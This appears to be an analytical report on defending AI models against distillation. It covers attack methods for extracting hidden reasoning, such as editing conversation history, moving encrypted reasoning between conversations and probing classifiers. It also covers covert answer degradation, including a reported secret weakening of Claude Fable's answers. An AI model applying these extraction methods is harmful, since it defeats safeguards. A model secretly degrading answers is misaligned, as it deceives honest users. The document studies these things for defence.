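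The agencies say that attackers switch routes automatically when a company blocks them. This weakens open escalation, in which the owner blocks a suspect or announces a lower level of service. The agencies also say that attackers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". Such checks weaken covert escalation, in which the owner changes the answers without saying so.

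An open block gives the attacker a clear signal after one request. Their software can resend the request through another account or cloud platform, where the owner may have less information about the sender. The attacker can also vary a blocked prompt until it gets through, and so learn roughly what triggers the detector. They also know that every answer they received before the block was genuine.

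Just Security reports that distillers replaced banned accounts within hours. It concludes that technical defenses alone amount to triage, because a company that succeeds in copying a model faces no serious consequences, and it argues for sanctions. That may understate what technical defenses can do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that newer methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

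Covert escalation avoids this signal and keeps the attacker on an account the owner is already watching. An attacker who notices a problem still has to work out when it began and which answers to throw away.

How long the secret lasts depends on how much the answers change. Suppose an attacker knows that a model normally gets 90% of certain mathematics questions right, and checks the answers that arrive through one account. To have a 90% chance of noticing a drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need roughly this many checked answers:

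| Accuracy of the altered answers | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|
| 89% | 8,000 |
| 85% | 360 |
| 70% | 30 |

The number of answers needed to detect a drop grows with the inverse square of its size, so a drop one-fifth as large takes over twenty times as many. The accounts Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. At that volume, a loss of one percentage point would escape notice on a single account, but an attacker could detect a five-point loss if about half of the account's questions had checkable answers. Mathematics and coding questions often do, and attackers want them for training anyway, so the check may not need extra queries. An attacker can also pool results from many accounts that use the same route.

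Accuracy checks would miss an alteration that leaves the final answer correct. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style. An attacker would have to look for these in other ways, such as by comparing the length or wording of answers from two accounts. The odd styles that Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested made answers measurably longer but gave only modest protection, so an alteration subtle enough to stay secret may offer little protection.

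### Deceiving the wrong customer

The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. According to SecureWorld and Paganini, the agencies reply that telling suspects about the downgrade would help them get around it.

Part of the disagreement is about how sure the owner must be. The agencies' summary recommends altering responses to "suspected" distillation, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the measure applies to "high-confidence" malicious requests. The difference matters a lot when extraction is rare, because most flags may then be wrong.

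Anthropic had already tried covert escalation for a related purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it openly sent requests flagged as distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it secretly weakened Fable's answers to requests that seemed to be about developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate, from the model's safety document (the system card), that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

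The small numbers did not reassure people. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours and came from both Anthropic's critics and safety researchers who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Anyone doing AI research had reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate, including the great majority whose answers Anthropic had left alone.

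Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic had thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives, but it now called this "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

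So secrecy may reduce the number of customers an owner wrongly flags, but it makes each error worse and harder to correct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that user complaints had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more accurate, and that people can't complain about a flag they never see. One commenter on the essay described an apparent false positive under the new, open policy. Fable handed over to Opus 4.8 while the commenter was checking doubtful mathematics in a published paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice.

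Other commenters disagreed about whether secrecy would fool a serious attacker. One predicted that Chinese companies would need only a few hours to learn to recognize weakened answers and would then treat them like refusals. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full ability might struggle to recognize them. The agencies' report of quality checks supports the first view, at least for distillers with several routes to the same model, because they can compare the answers, which a small business with one account can't do.

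Open escalation has not stopped extraction either. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5, although Anthropic had been openly diverting suspected distillation since the model's release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports only one case of misuse of a model in Fable's class, and that case is distillation. Diversion also leaves the attacker with a model worth distilling. SecureWorld reports that Z.AI is accused of distilling Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic diverted suspects.

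*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, raises a wider objection. A company that can secretly change its answers for distillers could do the same to a political party or a single person, and governments could press it to do so. Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed measures and prominently disclose any conditional ones. An owner could partly follow this suggestion by announcing that it alters answers for suspected distillers, without naming them. The agencies' advisory has already made the possibility public, and SecureWorld expects honest heavy users to wonder whether their own answers are being altered.

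Secretly altering answers is easiest to justify when the altered answers remain correct and the model's owner has evidence from outside the queries, such as metadata that leads to a known distiller. It is much harder to justify when the only evidence is that a classifier flagged a customer's prompts as suspicious. In that case, a measure the customer can see is better, even if it helps some attackers adapt, because the customer can appeal or go elsewhere.

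The agencies want companies to make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators and tell them about altered answers. The exception would be difficult to apply because some of the "researchers" a company told would be distillers. Anthropic found that the programs distillers most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts were those for education, security research and startups.

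## How Anthropic and OpenAI respond to suspected distillation

The US agencies advised AI companies to secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Most of the defenses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 are easier for a customer to notice. Both companies restrict access to their models' hidden reasoning, block requests that try to extract it, and close the accounts responsible.

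Anthropic described its new defenses against distillation on October 12, 2026. It worries that distillers release models almost as capable as the leading ones but without comparable safeguards. It says that the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) copied the cybersecurity skills of leading American models through distillation. Some of its defenses apply to every customer, and others only to traffic that looks suspicious.

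### Restrictions that need no suspicion

When a developer's program talks to Claude through the API, it resends the whole conversation with each new request, including Claude's earlier reasoning. The API returns that reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which Claude can read and continue from but the developer can't read.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's thinking blocks, but according to *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, a user could still get Claude to reveal a block's contents by editing the conversation that came before it. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and limits which accounts and models can use the block.

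| What must match | What happens if it doesn't | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation | The request fails, or the API drops the block if the developer has chosen that option | All accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only accounts dating from August 31, 2026 or later |
| The account, or one linked to it | The API drops the block and the request continues | Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
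| The model | The API drops the block and the request continues | Depends on the pair of models; Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1 |

The rule about models blocks a method that outside researchers had demonstrated. Javaheri and colleagues describe work in which a cheaper model from the same company revealed a stronger model's hidden reasoning. If several models can read a block, its contents are only as secure as the least protected model.

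The rule about accounts makes it harder for distillers to continue saved conversations after a ban. Anthropic's technical documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, adds a related measure that does depend on suspicion. The API can ignore thinking blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing, even when another account sends them. Unlike most responses to extraction, this can partly take back what the attacker has already collected, because an encrypted block is useless to a distiller who has not yet found a way to read it. It cannot take back reasoning that the distiller has already turned into plain text.

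Checking whether a conversation has changed should take very little computation compared with generating an answer. In the formula d + f·s, the strong measure's computation s is then close to zero, so running the check only on suspicion would save almost no computation. The main reason to limit the check is the trouble it causes honest developers.

Programs often edit earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as summarizing old messages to save space, inserting a reminder or changing the available tools. On the affected models, these edits now cause an error. A developer can have the API drop the mismatched reasoning instead, but Claude then answers without it, and Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes. A developer who removes a password or a customer's personal data from the history must also remove every thinking block after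 the point where that information first appeared.

Anthropic offers its own beta features for summarizing old messages and changing tools partway through a conversation. It also notes that an unedited conversation lets the API reuse more of its earlier processing, which lowers costs and response times, and that a leaked transcript no longer exposes private information in the reasoning. People who use Claude through Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

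Anthropic introduced the conversation check for new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. In effect, it used an account's creation date as a crude detector. This flags every new customer, so it would be a bad reason to ban anyone, but it is a reasonable way to decide who gets a mild restriction first. Distillers can avoid such a check by using older accounts. Anthropic closed that gap on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by applying the check to everyone.

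A general restriction can hinder distillation even if the company designed it for another purpose. Javaheri and colleagues cite a reported case in which a rival tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's cyber abilities. The attempt reportedly failed because a safeguard stops Fable from answering cybersecurity queries.

### Why two classifiers can need less computation than one

An attacker can also try to extract reasoning without breaking any of these rules, so Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such attempts. Running a powerful classifier on every exchange may take a lot of computation.

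Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design that avoids most of this work. Anthropic built it to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules, but the same design can save computation in a distillation detector.

The first stage is a probe, a very small detector that examines Claude's activations. These are numbers Claude already computes while processing an exchange, so the probe adds little computation and can screen all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second, more powerful classifier. Anthropic says the whole system requires about 1% more computation.

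An example with invented numbers shows where the saving comes from. The probe uses 0.001 times as much computation as an ordinary answer, the second classifier uses 0.2 times as much, and the probe passes on 4% of traffic. The average extra computation per request is

0.001 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.009

or just under 1%. Running the second classifier on every request would add 20%, about 22 times as much. Even if the second classifier used as much computation as a complete answer, the two-stage system would add only about 4%.

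The design can also keep false positives low. When the probe wrongly flags an honest request, the owner uses a little more computation and the customer notices nothing, so the owner can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack. If the probe flags 40,000 of a million honest requests and the second classifier wrongly blocks 2% of those, 800 honest requests are blocked, a false positive rate of 0.08%. That 2% is harder to achieve than it looks, because the honest requests that reach the second classifier are the ones that most resemble attacks.

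The second classifier is stronger than the probe, but it cannot correct the probe's misses, so an attacker who learns to get past the probe avoids both. If the probe catches 98% of extraction attempts and the second classifier blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93% overall.

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are probably easier to recognize than other kinds of distillation. Few customers need a model to reveal its protected reasoning, so a request for it can look suspicious on its own. But a distiller who only wants good answers to programming questions can ask them just as a programmer would, and Khilar's limit on query-based detectors still applies there. A low false positive rate for the first kind of request doesn't imply a low rate for the second.

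### Being wrongly blocked, and paying for it

In the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, 杨 (2026) gives the same false positive rate as 许, below 0.1%. 杨 also quotes Anthropic comparing the system's robustness to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

If the rate counts requests, 0.1% means that up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests are wrongly blocked. That is a rare annoyance for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but it matters more to a company whose software sends thousands of requests. The table assumes a rate of exactly 0.1%, with errors occurring at random.

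| Honest requests sent | Chance of at least one wrong block |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

Real errors would be less evenly spread, so an owner should also check how many honest accounts suffer repeated blocks.

Anthropic charges for blocked requests as long as it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of honest ones, so the policy costs honest customers little on average. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per request, a million honest requests would cost $50,000, including at most $50 for those wrongly blocked.

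The charge for blocked requests matters much more to an attacker who works by trial and error. If each attempt costs 5 cents and half succeed, the attacker pays 10 cents for each piece of extracted reasoning. If a better classifier lets only one attempt in 500 through, the price rises to $25. Without the charge, the attacker would pay only for successful attempts, so the price would stay at 5 cents however good the classifier was.

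Charging therefore deters extraction much as calibrated proof of work does, without making users' computers solve puzzles. Like any per-query price, it is a weaker deterrent against flat-rate subscribers. The company also has a small financial reason to tolerate false positives, since it earns money from them. The 0.1% condition limits this incentive, but the company itself measures whether it meets the condition.

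The most severe response is a ban. 杨 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. That number measures the amount of enforcement but not its effectiveness, because proxy networks replace the accounts they lose.

### What a 90 to 99% reduction can show

Anthropic bases its estimate of a 90 to 99% reduction in harvested data on what it calls early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The two ranges match, because a tenfold reduction is 90% and a hundredfold reduction is 99%. Distillers would still get ten times as much after a 90% reduction as after a 99% reduction.

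This is strong evidence that the measures disrupted the methods distillers had been using. A tenfold fall is too large to dismiss as a minor change in traffic. However, Anthropic can count only what it attributes to distillers, and distillers who have just lost a productive method have every reason to look for one that Anthropic won't recognize. In this invented example, the extraction that the company can see falls by 99%:

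| Reasoning tokens extracted (millions) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| By distillers the company detects | 1,000 | 10 |
| By distillers it misses | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 1,100 | 410 |

The true reduction is 63%. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close the real figures are to this, and the company itself may not know. Employees or outside testers could find out more by running secret practice campaigns through ordinary accounts. They would know exactly how much they had extracted, so they could measure what the detectors missed, at least for the methods they tried.

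The effect of any single measure is also hard to isolate because Anthropic was restricting thinking blocks, improving classifiers and banning accounts during the same period. Distillation comes in bursts, since a company may stop collecting data when it has enough to train its next model. In a comparison of the weeks before and after a defense was introduced, such a pause would look like a success for the defense.

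Even if the fall in reasoning tokens is measured perfectly, what the surrogate learns may not fall by the same amount, because distillers can still collect final answers, summaries of the reasoning and grades for other models' work. In Khilar's experiments, one model made all its gains in its first 100 queries, so cutting a campaign from 10,000 queries to 100 would not have helped. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues more generally that a defense can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, and Anthropic's figure describes only the distillers it was already watching.

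### How OpenAI stopped a campaign in July

OpenAI's report of September 30 describes a single campaign to extract protected reasoning. The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and got the model to reveal it there. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
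| July 1 | Low-level activity, which then gradually increased |
| July 24 and 25 | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, all fitting a similar pattern |
| July 28 | 15,000 suspicious users; OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation |

At the July 24 and 25 rate, each user sent an average of four prompts over two days. A detector that needs 50 or 100 queries from one account would have missed them all. A pattern shared by thousands of users revealed the campaign, and OpenAI could see that pattern only by comparing accounts.

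The operation ran for almost four weeks after its earliest known activity, which OpenAI dates to the first week of July. OpenAI may have found that activity later, while looking back through its records. If so, the detection delay was shorter than four weeks, although the attackers still had that long to collect reasoning. The number of suspicious users almost quadrupled in the last few days, so responding even a week later could have let the campaign grow much larger.

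OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its controls on new signups and infrastructure, and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. Unlike the bans, the fix also protects against attackers OpenAI never suspected. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, after OpenAI had stopped the campaign, so the bans may have ended the campaign before OpenAI had fixed every version of the vulnerability.

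OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more information, citing security. OpenAI did share details with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum because it believed their models had the same weakness. Sharing privately makes sense while other models are still vulnerable, but it means the public cannot check who was responsible or how many of the 15,000 "suspicious" users were innocent.

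### OpenAI's tests of extraction

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes a system that protects individual requests and investigates coordinated campaigns. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API now discards a model's earlier reasoning if someone edits the messages before it. Anthropic's API returns an error in the same situation unless the developer has chosen otherwise. The error interrupts the developer's program but lets them see what went wrong.

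OpenAI's classifiers also check the instructions that a model sends to outside tools for protected reasoning. Like Anthropic's probe, these checks run before anyone suspects the customer.

OpenAI measured its progress by having six AI models attack its systems. For reasoning from earlier prompts, O’Shei compares the results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for current requests come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news summary. The last column shows how many attempts one success would take on average.

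| Reasoning the attacker wants | Success rate before | Success rate after | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | 2 before, 500 after |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4 before, 111 after |

At the success rates of earlier requests, the 16,000 prompts of July 24 and 25 would have produced about 8,600 pieces of reasoning before the improvements and 32 after. The success rates are now low, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can make many attempts, so the company still needs to find and ban those accounts.

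Tests like these avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's estimate, because OpenAI knows how many attacks it launched and how many succeeded, and doesn't have to guess how many it missed. But the result covers only the attacks the six models tried. In July, the operators used a method OpenAI called novel, and a test built from known methods may not predict how a system will handle a new one. The two kinds of evidence work best together, since tests measure resistance to known attacks and traffic records show whether real distillers are extracting less.

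### Whether hiding the reasoning is worth it

The premise of this effort is that a distiller gains much more from the full reasoning than from the summary customers can see. OpenAI tested this with pairs of surrogate models built on the same base model. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), one model in each pair was trained on exact reasoning traces and the other on summaries and final answers. The model trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei adds that the advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning.

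The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning almost erased that advantage, don't necessarily contradict this. They tested only mathematics, where a program can easily check the final answer and reinforcement learning works well. OpenAI studied coding and security work, and more reinforcement learning might have closed the gap there too. For now, hiding the full reasoning looks more useful for protecting long technical tasks than mathematics, but it is unlikely to stop a capable distiller on its own.

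Hiding the reasoning also affects every customer. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. The reasoning may show the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone who can't read it may not notice until the agent has done something destructive. Summaries reduce this problem if they mention the warning signs, but customers can't check what a summary left out.

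An owner could in principle show full reasoning only to trusted customers. That would help companies supervise legitimate agents, but it would also make their accounts more valuable to distillers.

### Banning whole networks

OpenAI bans accounts once it trusts its evidence of distillation. 新智元 reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, and that the rate rose sharply in the summer. When it identifies a coordinated group, it bans the whole network at once. OpenAI says it aims to reduce the data distillers get and to make collecting it slower and more expensive.

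A detector like Khilar's flags only a minority of a campaign's accounts, but a company can make up for this by banning the whole network. If payment records or shared infrastructure link the flagged accounts to the others, the company can close them all before the attacker has time to adapt.

These connections can also lead a company to ban honest customers. A university department might share a payment method with a distiller in another department, or a small business might unknowingly buy access from the same reseller as a distiller. If 1% of 20,000 bans in a week were wrong, 200 honest customers would lose their accounts. A company can reduce this harm by permanently closing only the accounts it has separate evidence against, and suspending the others while a person checks the connection.

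## Which settings justify the extra computation

Anthropic and OpenAI apply some protections to every customer and others only to customers they suspect. The formula d + f·s covers only computation, so a model owner choosing between these approaches needs a rule that also includes the loss if the model is copied and the harm to honest users.

### A rule for flagged and unflagged traffic

Take any group of requests, such as everything a detector flagged in the past week. Let p be the chance that a request in the group belongs to an extraction attempt. Let L be the loss that the strong measure averts for each extraction request, s the cost of applying the measure to one request, and h the harm it does when the request comes from an honest user. With L, s and h in dollars, the measure is worth applying to the group when

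p·L > s + (1 − p)·h

The left side is the average benefit per request, and the right side is the average cost. Solving for p gives the confidence an owner needs before acting:

p > (s + h) / (L + h)

A detector divides traffic into flagged and unflagged groups, and the owner can apply the rule to each. The detector used earlier catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest ones. Suppose the strong measure costs 2 cents per request and does 50 cents' worth of harm to an honest user. One owner runs a translation service and loses $1 for each extraction request. Another sells a model that could help someone build a weapon and loses $1,000 for each. All these figures are invented.

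| Group of requests | p | Average cost of the measure | Loss averted, translation service | Loss averted, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% extraction, flagged | 75% | $0.14 | $0.75 | $752 |
| 1% extraction, unflagged | 0.1% | $0.52 | $0.001 | $1.01 |
| 0.01% extraction, flagged | 2.9% | $0.51 | $0.03 | $29 |
| 0.01% extraction, unflagged | 0.001% | $0.52 | $0.00001 | $0.01 |

When 1% of traffic is extraction, the translation service should escalate, because the measure saves more than it costs only on flagged requests. The dangerous model should have an always-on defense, since the measure costs 52 cents per request and averts $1.01 in losses even on unflagged ones. When only 0.01% of traffic is extraction, the translation service should not use the measure even on flagged requests, and the dangerous model should have it on flagged requests only. A detector is therefore useful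 for this decision only if flagged and unflagged requests should be treated differently.

Most of the cost in these examples is harm to honest users. With 1% extraction, applying the measure to unflagged traffic is worthwhile only if L is above about $510. If the measure did no harm, that threshold would fall to $20. A harmless always-on defense is therefore much easier to justify than a harmful one, even if it takes more computation.

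L includes only the loss that the measure prevents. If an adaptive attacker can undo most of an antidistillation method's effect, L is small even if the theft would be disastrous. L also depends on how many requests the theft takes. A $1 million loss comes to $20,000 per request if the attacker needs 50 requests, but only 10 cents per request if they need 10 million. Real projects vary about as widely in scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes university researchers in Shanghai who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba itself between May and July 2026.

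The settings below differ mainly in L and h:

| Setting | Loss from a copy | Harm from a wrong flag | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced model | Small | Small to moderate | Ordinary limits, little or no escalation |
| Spam, malware or fraud filter | Large, sometimes after few queries | A missed attack or a blocked customer | Inexpensive limits for everyone |
| Medical or drug-discovery model | Moderate to large | Possibly an injury | Identity checks, delay or refusal |
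| Frontier model with dangerous abilities | Possibly enormous | Depends on the response | Mild measures for everyone, severe ones on strong evidence |

### Models that are easy to replace

A defense against extraction is pointless for a model that anyone can download, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, because the owner loses almost nothing when someone copies it. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This distillation was lawful. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models.

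Defending a closed model may also bring little benefit if a free one does the same job. Nathan Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest models are often not the easiest to learn from, and that open models may make better teachers because developers can modify them. A distiller refused by one company may therefore lose little by switching to an open model.

For image classifiers, the cost of labeling pictures by hand gives a rough idea of what a copy is worth. Shafran and colleagues estimate this cost at up to $2,400 for CIFAR-10. If a copy made with 50,000 queries cost the owner that much, L would be just under 5 cents. Even in a flagged group where 75% of requests are extraction, the measure in the earlier example would avert less than 4 cents of loss per request and cost 14 cents. The owner could reasonably set only ordinary rate limits.

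### Filters that attackers want to get past

A spam filter may be worth protecting even if it is cheap to rebuild, because a spammer with a copy can test thousands of versions of a message in private and send only the ones that pass.

Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *SODA* (unrelated to the extraction attack of the same name), studied models that companies install on customers' phones. The phone's user can query such a model offline without limit, much as an attacker could query a stolen copy of a filter. In one example, a model accepts or rejects pictures for a social network. An attacker works out which features most affect the model's decision, then slightly distorts a forbidden picture until the model accepts it. Atrey and colleagues tested the general method on models that recognize handwritten digits and physical activities. Random changes to the input exploited the boundaries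 between classes in 96% to 100% of cases.

In one study, researchers found that as few as 50 queries could reveal useful information about a model's rules, whereas training a full surrogate usually takes thousands. Their detector recognized misuse with 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries. That is fast for a history-based detector, but an attacker who needs only 50 queries may be nearly finished when detected. A filter's owner therefore has good reason to restrict everyone from the start, by returning only "accept" or "reject" and limiting how often each sender can try.

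Those restrictions take almost no computation, which is important for a filter that handles a lot of traffic. A mail service that checks a billion messages a day would spend $20 million a day on a measure that cost 2 cents per message. At that volume, the cost of computation alone may rule out an always-on defense, even one that doesn't harm honest users.

Attackers can sometimes test an attack without stealing a copy of the model that guards against it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, to rebuild it until it went undetected. A copy of a security product's filter is less useful to attackers who can buy the product and test against it. But a criminal who tests a bank's fraud filter with real payments risks losing a stolen card each time. A copy of the filter removes that risk, so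 L is probably larger for the bank.

False answers are a poor response in either case because they may let malware through or block a genuine payment. Retraining the filter regularly is safer and reduces L, because old copies then predict the current filter's behavior less accurately.

### Medicine and drug discovery

Medical models can be expensive to build, since the training data may come from patients or laboratory experiments. The owner could lose a lot of money if someone copies the model, but a false answer could do much greater harm to an honest user.

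*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* describes a defense called GraphRP and tests it on models that predict the properties of molecules. GraphRP represents each molecule as a network of linked atoms and compares its structure with typical structures from the training data. If the molecule looks unfamiliar, GraphRP disturbs the model's internal calculations so that the prediction changes. On a small dataset for predicting whether compounds cause mutations, GraphRP lowered one surrogate's accuracy from 76.5% to 60.3% and the accuracy for honest users from 94.5% to 93.2%. It added only about 7% to the response time.

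This is good protection for little computation, but chemists would run the same risk as the clinic whose new camera made its scans look unfamiliar. They look for new molecules, but the accuracy tests used only molecules from the familiar datasets. GraphRP also gives its altered predictions about the same confidence as genuine ones, so a chemist would have no warning. If the model wrongly predicted that a promising compound was inactive, the chemist might discard it and never learn of the mistake. A false reading of a retina scan could hurt a patient sooner than a dangerous compound labeled safe, which later laboratory tests would probably catch, though only after the company had spent money on it.

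GraphRP's false positive rate was below 6%. Suppose that it is exactly 6%, that the detector catches 90% of extraction requests, and that 1% of requests are extraction. Then only about 13% of flags are correct. If a false prediction does $1,000 of harm to an honest user, altering flagged answers is worthwhile only when L is above about $6,600. If the owner instead holds the answer until the customer proves their identity, and the delay does $5 of harm, the required L falls to about $33. (The harm figures and the 90% are invented.)

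In the GraphRP tests, giving false answers protected the model better than refusing unfamiliar queries. But the owner should compare the two responses on the whole margin, p·L − s − (1 − p)·h, because a refusal that averts half as much loss may still be the better choice if it does a hundredth of the harm.

As an intermediate step, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Identity checks may suit medical models even better, because their customers are often hospitals and drug companies that the owner can check once, before granting access. A delay is acceptable to a chemist screening compounds overnight, but not to a doctor treating an emergency patient.

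### Frontier models with dangerous abilities

For the most capable language models, the loss includes any harm other people do with a copy that lacks the original's safeguards. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when the answers it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the distilled model acquiring general reasoning ability, which improves its performance on many tasks.

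If this is right, protecting only answers about viruses or hacking isn't enough. Answers to ordinary requests for code or logical reasoning could also make a surrogate more dangerous, so leaving them unprotected risks some of the same loss.

That loss depends on a probability nobody knows. Suppose a campaign of 10 million requests produces a surrogate that raises the chance of a trillion-dollar attack by one in a thousand. The expected loss is $1 billion, or $100 per extraction request. With the earlier costs and 1% extraction, that loss justifies escalation, but it justifies an always-on measure only if the computation and harm together come to less than about 10 cents per request. If the surrogate raises the chance by only one in a million, the loss is 10 cents per extraction request, and even escalation isn't worthwhile.

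An attacker may also learn the same skills elsewhere. Anthropic reports that after Claude Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy its cyber abilities, Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Protecting Fable still kept its best cyber answers from Zhipu, but society avoided only the additional harm from Zhipu learning from Fable rather than from the substitutes. A company that considers only its own sales will tend to underestimate L, because other people would suffer most of the damage from a biological or cyber attack.

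The rule needs a correction when innocent people are behind the extraction requests. Over ten days, Anthropic found, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. If Anthropic had altered those answers, it would have misled people who had no idea that they were part of a distillation campaign. If a share r of extraction requests come from such users, the rule becomes

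p·L > s + (1 − p)·h + p·r·h

In the translation example, if every extraction request came from such a user, the cost of acting on flagged traffic would rise from 14 to 52 cents. The measure would still be worth its cost, but by a much smaller margin. A refusal would inconvenience these customers too, but it would not leave them relying on a false answer.

### The dispute over what distillation costs

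The rule is easy to apply once the owner knows L, but even the commercial part of L is disputed for frontier models. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which call distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy, say it greatly shortens development and reduces spending. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Just Security adds that American companies invest billions in training and have a harder time recovering the money through subscriptions and API fees when a rival copies a model's abilities and gives them away.

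Some of the alleged loss is military. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarizes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used answers from American models to train smaller, specialized ones. These smaller models can run locally without the computing power needed to build a frontier model, so they might matter to a government even if they took no customers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

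People disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

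The technical case for a smaller L is that the victim's answers mostly give a surrogate a good start, and its largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning. Beren (2026) makes this argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI developer that distills other models. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that a model can do without that start, though it learns less efficiently. A Chinese company that lost access to Claude could also pay human experts to write out solutions, as American companies do. On this view, the loss from distillation is the time and money it saves a rival compared with the next-best source of data, not the full value of the rival's model.

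Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less important, but expects it to help when a model enters a new field. For instance, a developer with no good examples of advanced physics reasoning could collect some from a leading model and use them for initial training. This fits OpenAI's finding that surrogates trained on full reasoning kept an advantage in cybersecurity after light reinforcement learning. L may therefore be largest for a model's newest abilities and fall as open models catch up. An owner could protect each new model strictly at release and relax the measures later.

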